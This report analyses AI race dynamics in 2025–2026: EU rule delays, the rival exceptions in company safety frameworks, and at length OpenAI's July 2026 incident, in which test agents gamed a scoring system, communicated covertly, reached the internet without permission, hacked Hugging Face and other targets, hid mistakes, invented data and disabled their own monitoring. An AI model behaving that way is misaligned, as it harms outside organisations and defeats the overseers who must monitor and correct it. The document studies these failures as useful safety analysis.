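The European Union postponed some of its AI rules without claiming that a particular rival was about to win. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps choose job applicants or assess borrowers. Companies were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a wider effort to cut regulation and make European companies more competitive. Europeans had been worrying for some time about falling behind both the United States and China.

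According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, EU governments gave final approval to the law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. It delays the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, now start on 2 August 2028.

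The EU also had reasons other than competitiveness to delay and simplify the AI Act. The official aims included reducing the regulatory burden and solving problems in applying the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* adds that companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would set out how to comply. Companies cannot easily comply without those standards, so some delay would have been reasonable even if Europe had no competitors. The lack of standards is a weaker explanation for why European leaders also wanted simpler rules.

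The National Law Review warns against treating the law as a general pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the law bans additional uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The law also left in place the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The delay therefore did little to change how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a new model for catastrophic risks. It mainly affects people whom a faulty hiring or credit system might treat unfairly, because they must wait longer for the Act's protection.

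The new deadline may create some haste. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems already on the market when the duties begin can benefit from a grace period. To qualify, a supplier must have put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, and it can then keep selling the same design unless it changes it significantly. That gives a supplier with an unfinished product a reason to launch before December 2027, and afterwards a reason to avoid large changes, including some that might make the product safer.

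## Company safety rules that loosen when a rival moves

Lawmakers have mostly left developers to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first safety framework for this in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave some room to loosen the rules if competitors are careless.

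### How a framework binds a developer

In a safety framework, a developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and promises certain safeguards if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels. A model is "High" in biology if it could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

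Such promises help because the company makes them before it knows what it will have to give up to keep them. Staff who want to delay a launch can then point to the rule, as Anthropic's testers could in February 2025. But nobody outside the company enforces the rule. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company can also rewrite the framework. The main pressure on it to keep its word is the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, which an exception for rivals reduces.

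### What the three companies wrote

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
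- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are fairly strict, and neither a rival's lead nor an ordinary product launch meets them. The argument for loosening the rules is based on marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can get dangerous help from a competitor's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects fewer people.

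However, a separate passage lets OpenAI's internal group consider rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce when the group does so, so a competitor's carelessness could influence a decision without the public knowing.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. In a footnote to the May 2025 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in urging the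 US government to act.

The main text of that policy was much stricter. Anthropic promised to withdraw the model if it could not provide the required safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute. It also promised to pause training of comparable or stronger models until its security was good enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes rivals' models in its ordinary risk assessment. One factor in deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable is whether another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. If so, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk. Google does not consider this factor when it assesses the deployment of models that could automate AI research. That makes sense, because a careless competitor does not make Google's own system easier to control.

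| | What triggers the exception | Must the company announce it? | Must it stay safer than the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes or nears a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk | No |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | A public model is similarly capable and less protected | No | No |

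Google has also changed its wording on security against theft. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it might adjust its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. By April 2026, the comparison was with public models that had weaker security. The change removed a condition that gave some evidence that an ability was harmless.

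Google also writes that some precautions protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. This is probably true of security against theft, since a thief can steal from the least protected company. It is less true of precautions against accidents, because a developer that controls its own system at least prevents the accidents that system would have caused.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

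On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It separated the precautions it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry needed, and it dropped its promise to pause. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

Anthropic's main reason for loosening its safety rules was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

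Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply without a race:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick biology tests, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- The federal government had put competitiveness ahead of safety, so a company that sounded the alarm could not count on regulation to follow.
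- One company may be unable to provide some future safeguards alone. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic loosened its promise because of a forecast. It feared that a careful developer would pause and careless ones would take over, but it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 had been a reasonable burden, so its experience did not show that caution would make it fall behind its rivals. Anthropic can fairly reply that later safeguards would be far more burdensome, and that a company should change such a rule before a crisis rather than during one.

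The revision also reversed the starting point. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them in certain situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
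- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments apply only when AI is "highly capable", meaning that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

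Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is a written version of Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. It has the weakness that Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, because it depends on the lead the company thinks it has. Even a false report that a rival was close would release Anthropic from the duty to wait. Uncertainty would too, since the duty requires clear evidence of a lead. Under the old policy, uncertainty about rivals left the strict safeguards in place.

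Anthropic did add some checks. If it decides to go ahead when AI poses a high risk across the industry, and the risk from competitors is a major part of its case, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this did not commit it to pausing.

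### Has anyone used these exceptions?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI still appears to be using its April 2025 framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new one was on the way, but OpenAI does not seem to have published it. The latest known version of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the February structure. Google DeepMind's latest known version is from 17 April 2026.

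No company appears to have invoked an exception that lets it loosen its safety rules in response to a rival. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so, and there is no sign that it did. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the exception in its footnote. Google could have taken a rival's weak safeguards into account without telling anyone, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence that it didn't.

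OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the summer of 2026, though it arguably had an opportunity to loosen them when downloadable Chinese models rivalled its own at finding security flaws. After a security incident in July, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time and said this required stronger safeguards.

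OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It still paused temporarily without waiting for its rivals. But it did so after an incident involving its own models, so the pause does not show that OpenAI would accept the same disadvantage because of a test result alone.

### Do careless developers take over if careful ones stop?

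The strongest case for a careful developer staying in the race is that it might win instead of a careless one. Suppose the careful developer's AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the careless developer's has a 20% chance, and only the winner's AI matters. If the careful developer quits, the risk is 20%. If it stays and has a 50% chance of winning, the risk falls to 12.5%, the average of the two.

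But the careful developer's presence may make both developers hurry. If that raises their risks to 10% and 30%, the average is 20% again, and staying in the race has not reduced it.

Safety frameworks usually govern whether to keep a safeguard that slows development, which is a smaller decision than whether to quit the race. Suppose strict rules slow the careful developer so much that it wins only 30% of the time, and looser rules would raise this to 50%.

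| What the careful developer does | Its own risk | Rival's risk | Its chance of winning | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quits | – | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Stays, without speeding up the race | 5% | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Stays, and both hurry | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Keeps strict rules and falls behind | 5% | 20% | 30% | 15.5% |
| Loosens its rules to keep up | 12% | 20% | 50% | 16% |

In this example, loosening the rules makes the world safer only if the developer's own risk stays below 11%. Staying ahead of a careless rival can therefore justify some loosening, but that justification soon disappears as the developer becomes careless too.

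The calculation changes if both developers' systems can cause a disaster, as in a market with several AI companies. If the careful developer's 5% risk and its rival's 20% risk are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 24%, compared with 20% if the rival were alone. To bring the total back to 20%, the careful developer's research and example would have to cut the rival's risk to about 15.8%.

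To apply the argument to a real decision, a company would need to measure:

- the risk from its own system and from its rivals' systems, with and without the safeguard in question;
- how much the safeguard delays it, and how much that delay reduces its chance of leading;
- how much its presence speeds up its rivals;
- how much its safety research, example and lobbying make them safer;
- whether one winner's system poses most of the danger, or several developers' systems do.

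Nobody has good figures for the danger posed by a company's own models or its competitors'. Anthropic has complained that tests are ambiguous, which implies that it often can't measure the danger of its own models, and it knows less about its competitors'. A company that can't estimate its own risk can't reliably show that the world is safer because it stayed in the race.

Some evidence suggests that a careful company can influence its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which Anthropic counts as a success for its "race to the top". Copying a framework is weaker evidence than copying the safeguards, though some companies also adopted similar filters to block help with biological weapons. A company that stops alone may also have some effect, since the other labs in Gan's model slowed somewhat when one stopped.

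### When every company can cite another

Critics objected to OpenAI's exception as soon as it appeared. Those who responded included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2025). The danger is that each company loosens its rules because another has, and none accepts responsibility for the result.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival only partly limits this danger. If OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a similar model that blocks 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be safer than the rival. If another company then releases one that blocks 70%, OpenAI could drop to 71%. The least careful developer would set the standard, and users can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model. OpenAI's other conditions, especially the one about overall risk, would have to prevent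 this decline. But each step might add too little danger to count as meaningful, even if the steps together added a great deal.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without adding the public risk reports Anthropic introduced alongside it. They also think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Announcing a pause gets the attention of the public and governments, probably much more than publishing a worrying report and carrying on.

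They still came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises it would not follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. Leaving the promise in place and later using the footnote would also have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

This is a good defence of stating an exception openly. Outsiders can criticise a written exception and check whether the company met its conditions, which they can't do when a company quietly ignores a promise. But the defence doesn't show that Anthropic had to promise so little. Williams and Freund suggest commitments the company could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

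The old promise also seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company says its staff developed better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because the promise made safeguards a condition of launch. A promise can have this effect even if the company might eventually have broken it, so replacing it with a goal has a downside.

The exceptions may matter less than how vague the rest of a framework is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, points out that the framework's sections on safeguards do not state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company with that much discretion can release a model early without mentioning a competitor.

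### What the law prevents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification. The law makes it harder to loosen a framework secretly but does not forbid loosening it, and a company could presumably cite competition as the justification. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

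These laws only partly constrain the promises discussed here, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe their legal compliance in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework covering SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the exception for rivals, still describes the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its scaling policy. A company can therefore weaken a voluntary promise without necessarily changing the document it is legally required to follow.

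The EU has more power over the result. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It could in principle object to a model with inadequate safeguards even if the developer's own framework allowed such safeguards. The Commission does not yet appear to have decided whether a rival's carelessness would excuse them.

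## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and the warnings before them

Company safety frameworks mostly set conditions for releasing a model, but the accident with the clearest evidence of haste at an AI developer happened during internal testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its new models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests needed to move quickly.

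### The e-mails and the answer

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that the two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the newest models "were not being appropriately monitored during testing". They worried that OpenAI could neither judge how advanced the models were nor keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

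A longer Chinese-language summary from 凤凰网, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised such concerns for months. Some had asked about flaws in the software that OpenAI used for everyday security. The two employees said the company either ignored these questions or acted too slowly.

The Times saw the e-mails, so they are better evidence than someone's memory of a meeting. But the published accounts don't date them, name the models or explain why the release date mattered. In their reported answer, the executives talked about a schedule and did not mention a rival. A company may also set a release date to suit its customers or investors, so the e-mails don't establish that competition caused the haste they show.

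*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the company. They said employees took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders facing such tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

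These are impressions of what managers wanted, and DePue was writing about AI leaders in general, but several insiders formed similar impressions over about four years. An outsider, Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security, held a similar view. He said OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown very fast and concentrated on beating competitors.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He said it was improving its safety practices, recognised that it had to do so faster, and had slowed some AI development. Pusateri did not dispute the e-mails in the reported parts of his reply.

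### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI used it to decide what safeguards a model would need, and ran it on models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the 27 June alert.

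| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing |
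| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet connect the attack with OpenAI |
| 13–19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also got into systems used by customers of other companies. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

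Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Others had doubts but carried on when another agent told them to go ahead. The harm was limited, but no person had ordered the attack, and OpenAI took 22 days from the June alert to begin stopping the tests.

### The other cases

The Hugging Face incident was one of many. By the end of September the Times had counted about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems broke into organisations or tried to. The targets included the websites of US government agencies. Agents had also hidden mistakes, invented data and moved files to the open internet without permission. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

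In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

No published account connects the Medicare breach to a launch date. The cluster of cases in May and June is also weak evidence that release pressure caused the incidents. In those months OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, but it was also starting the training runs that produced the model behind the July attack. Either a busy release schedule or a new kind of model could explain the cluster.

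### What OpenAI and METR name as causes

OpenAI attributes the attack partly to the way it trained its models. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The company later found that attempts to cheat had become more common during one training run, and that training had rewarded some of them. It also found rare cases of agents learning to communicate without permission, probably because OpenAI trained other agents to work in teams.

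The test then gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and they took greater risks the longer they worked. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it, so much of the attack could not have improved their scores.

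OpenAI also blames its own precautions:

- It did not give the models under test the instructions and controls that its customers' version of ChatGPT has. In later trials, these cut the tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold.
- It had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. It used this on many training runs but not on these tests.
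- The people who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on the agents. Greenblatt (2026) summarises it in a post with the same title. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*, METR thinks the agents began communicating because OpenAI had unintentionally set them an impossible task.

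METR and Redwood took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards or its own investigation. It also covered only one week, although the agents had been using message boards since May. So they could find out why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI had left the agents unmonitored.

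OpenAI's summary of the causes does not mention the employees' e-mails, a release schedule or competitors. This omission is only weak evidence that they played no part, because the company was investigating itself and was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had offered a more general explanation, suggesting that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything the models could do (Forlini, 2026). That may explain why OpenAI had not expected the attack, but it explains less about June, when OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert.

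### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI slowed down considerably after the attack. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was concerned because of the attack and early evidence that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI was slowing both the development and release of new models.

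By 26 August some research had restarted, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now required software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it used tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this rule had existed in June and the alert had counted as severe enough, the on-call staff would have had to show that it was false to let the evaluation continue.

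Securing OpenAI's internal systems also took engineers away from other work. Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, took charge of the effort and reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it in August. In November the company announced that outside researchers would join what it called a security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

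In late September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. In October it described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

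OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished flagship model is the clearest sign that its priorities had changed. Before the attack, its executives had put the release date ahead of employees' worries about testing. In September, the company gave up a release because of researchers' worries. But by then a public attack and scrutiny from several governments had made carelessness much riskier for the company. OpenAI may have changed its view of the danger, or only its view of how much another accident would harm the company.

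OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after giving up its predecessor, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world. OpenAI may have lost customers because of the delay, but its models did not fall hopelessly behind. If the executives who hurried the earlier tests feared that a delay of a few weeks would do irreversible damage, they were probably wrong.

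### Did haste cause the attack?

The best evidence that haste contributed is that the employees had warned about monitoring, and OpenAI later admitted that missing monitoring was one of the faults. OpenAI says its current software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the attack. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

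The release-date explanation does not easily fit the main model, which was never going to be released. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as a research prototype for internal use, so a deadline for commercial models could not have directly hurried a test of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but METR's evidence suggests that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

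It could have had an indirect effect. The two employees asked for better monitoring of tests, and a system built for the models awaiting release might have covered the prototype too. Engineers busy with a launch also have less time to extend monitoring to research projects. Both are plausible, but nothing published shows that either happened.

Better monitoring might not have delayed a release much. OpenAI already had software that could read an agent's reasoning while a test ran. Extending it would have taken engineers' time and compute, which are scarce at a company in a race, but monitoring a test doesn't necessarily make it take longer. The executives may therefore have rejected a precaution that would have barely slowed them down. The premise that moving faster requires giving up caution is weak because some precautions may take little time.

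The July restart may be a better example of haste. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and by 8 July tests were running again and agents had set up a new message board. Those in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. They may have restarted the tests to keep to a schedule. They may also have believed they had fixed the problem, since they did not know about the other team's discovery in May. It is unclear from the published accounts who approved the restart or why.

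### Older faults and shared ones

Some of the causes would probably exist without a race, because a patient developer using reinforcement learning could also train a model that cheats. Researchers have known for at least a decade that this method can reward cheating. OpenAI illustrates this with an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the course. Haste matters more to whether anyone notices the cheating. OpenAI found the rise in cheating only when it reviewed its records after the attack. A slower company might have looked before the next test.

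OpenAI also had security weaknesses that had little to do with any particular launch. Reuters' sources said anyone at the company with access to its code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, but its head of security later apologised and the company paid them $6,500.

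OpenAI staff complained about security before ChatGPT existed, so the chatbot race that ChatGPT started cannot be the original cause of the problems they described. Rivalry in general may still have contributed, because OpenAI was competing long before then and its founders had wanted to beat Google from the beginning. Most of the early complaints also concerned spies and thieves. They show that OpenAI neglected security, but they don't show that better protection against spies would have stopped its own agents.

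Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, in which their most advanced AI left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. This makes it harder to blame the attack only on OpenAI executives' dismissal of a warning, because nobody has reported that managers at the other three companies dismissed a similar one.

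Competition may still have contributed to the incidents. All four companies compete with each other and train agents in similar ways, so we'd expect incidents at all four whether competition makes developers careless or the training is at fault. The incidents therefore don't favor either explanation. The structural-genomics groups were so useful to Hill and Stein because they did similar work without racing, but no such group trains frontier models.

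Comparing the companies might be more informative. OpenAI has the most known cases, and experts told the Times that some of its cases were the most disturbing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, partly blames poor security and careless training at OpenAI in particular, though he thinks other companies are not much better. If the four companies face similar competitive pressure, something else must explain why OpenAI did worse. But its total may also be high because it searched its records thoroughly after the attack and published what it found.

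Haste was probably one reason the tests went unmonitored, because employees had pointed out the problem and executives responded with a deadline. The evidence that haste made the agents cheat is much weaker. It is reasonable to infer from what insiders say about OpenAI that competition caused the haste, but no published document shows it.

### Records that would settle it

OpenAI probably holds most of the missing evidence. The full e-mails would show which models the employees meant and whether the executives mentioned a competitor. Release schedules that recorded every change and the reason for it would show whether dates moved when a rival launched something. A list of requests for more time or monitoring would be even more useful, especially if it included those that managers refused. If managers refused mostly when a competitor was about to launch, competition would be the likely reason.

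The on-call staff's notes from 27 June and those of whoever approved the July restart would also help. Mention of a deadline for finishing the test would support the race explanation, while a remark that the activity looked harmless would suggest poor judgement or missing information.

OpenAI could also compare the number of incidents per hour of agent work in projects with tight deadlines and in slower ones. Hurried projects might look safer if they involve models close to release, which get more safeguards than research prototypes. Better monitoring would also increase the number of reported incidents, because staff would notice more of them. A fair comparison would match projects with similar models, tasks and safeguards, and apply the same monitoring software to all their old records.

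METR has asked companies to log incidents like these systematically and to let independent investigators examine the most serious ones. Its proposal centers on finding out why the agents acted as they did. Investigating the race would require finding out the same about managers, using schedules and internal messages as well as transcripts. In September, Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. By October, METR had reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). The test found several ways for an agent to avoid being monitored, but it could not show why OpenAI had not built the monitoring software sooner.

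Employees may now be less willing to supply the missing information. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the company's rules, which it was still developing at the time, and that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute about why they lost their jobs. But the public knows about the ignored warnings only because two employees talked to reporters without permission.

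## The dispute over slowing down, September to December 2026

OpenAI's two employees had warned their managers in private. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing but not stopping the growth of AI's abilities, so that safety work can keep up.

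OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. A simpler explanation is that both companies had just discovered their agents acting against instructions on other people's computers. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped companies would pause next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

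### From a resignation to an accord

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 172 million views by the time of publication. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

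Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition between them makes this legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

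Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the essay within hours, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Parekh also notes that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days earlier. President Trump answered with a series of posts about winning the race. Leavy (2026) took his side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

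On 29 September leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks:

- controls inside the company on what its models can do and how well aligned they are;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
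- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board.

None of these restricts how fast a company may go, and the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who still advises Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the same day, OpenAI presented new products that can act more independently.

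The White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents, in connection with a Chinese state visit that September. Amodei later welcomed it in a footnote. A hotline could keep an accident from looking like an attack, a danger Scott Sagan saw in flying armed bombers near the radar at Thule. But neither government would learn from a call after an accident how fast the other was developing AI, so the hotline does little to make a joint slowdown possible.

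### What the companies delayed

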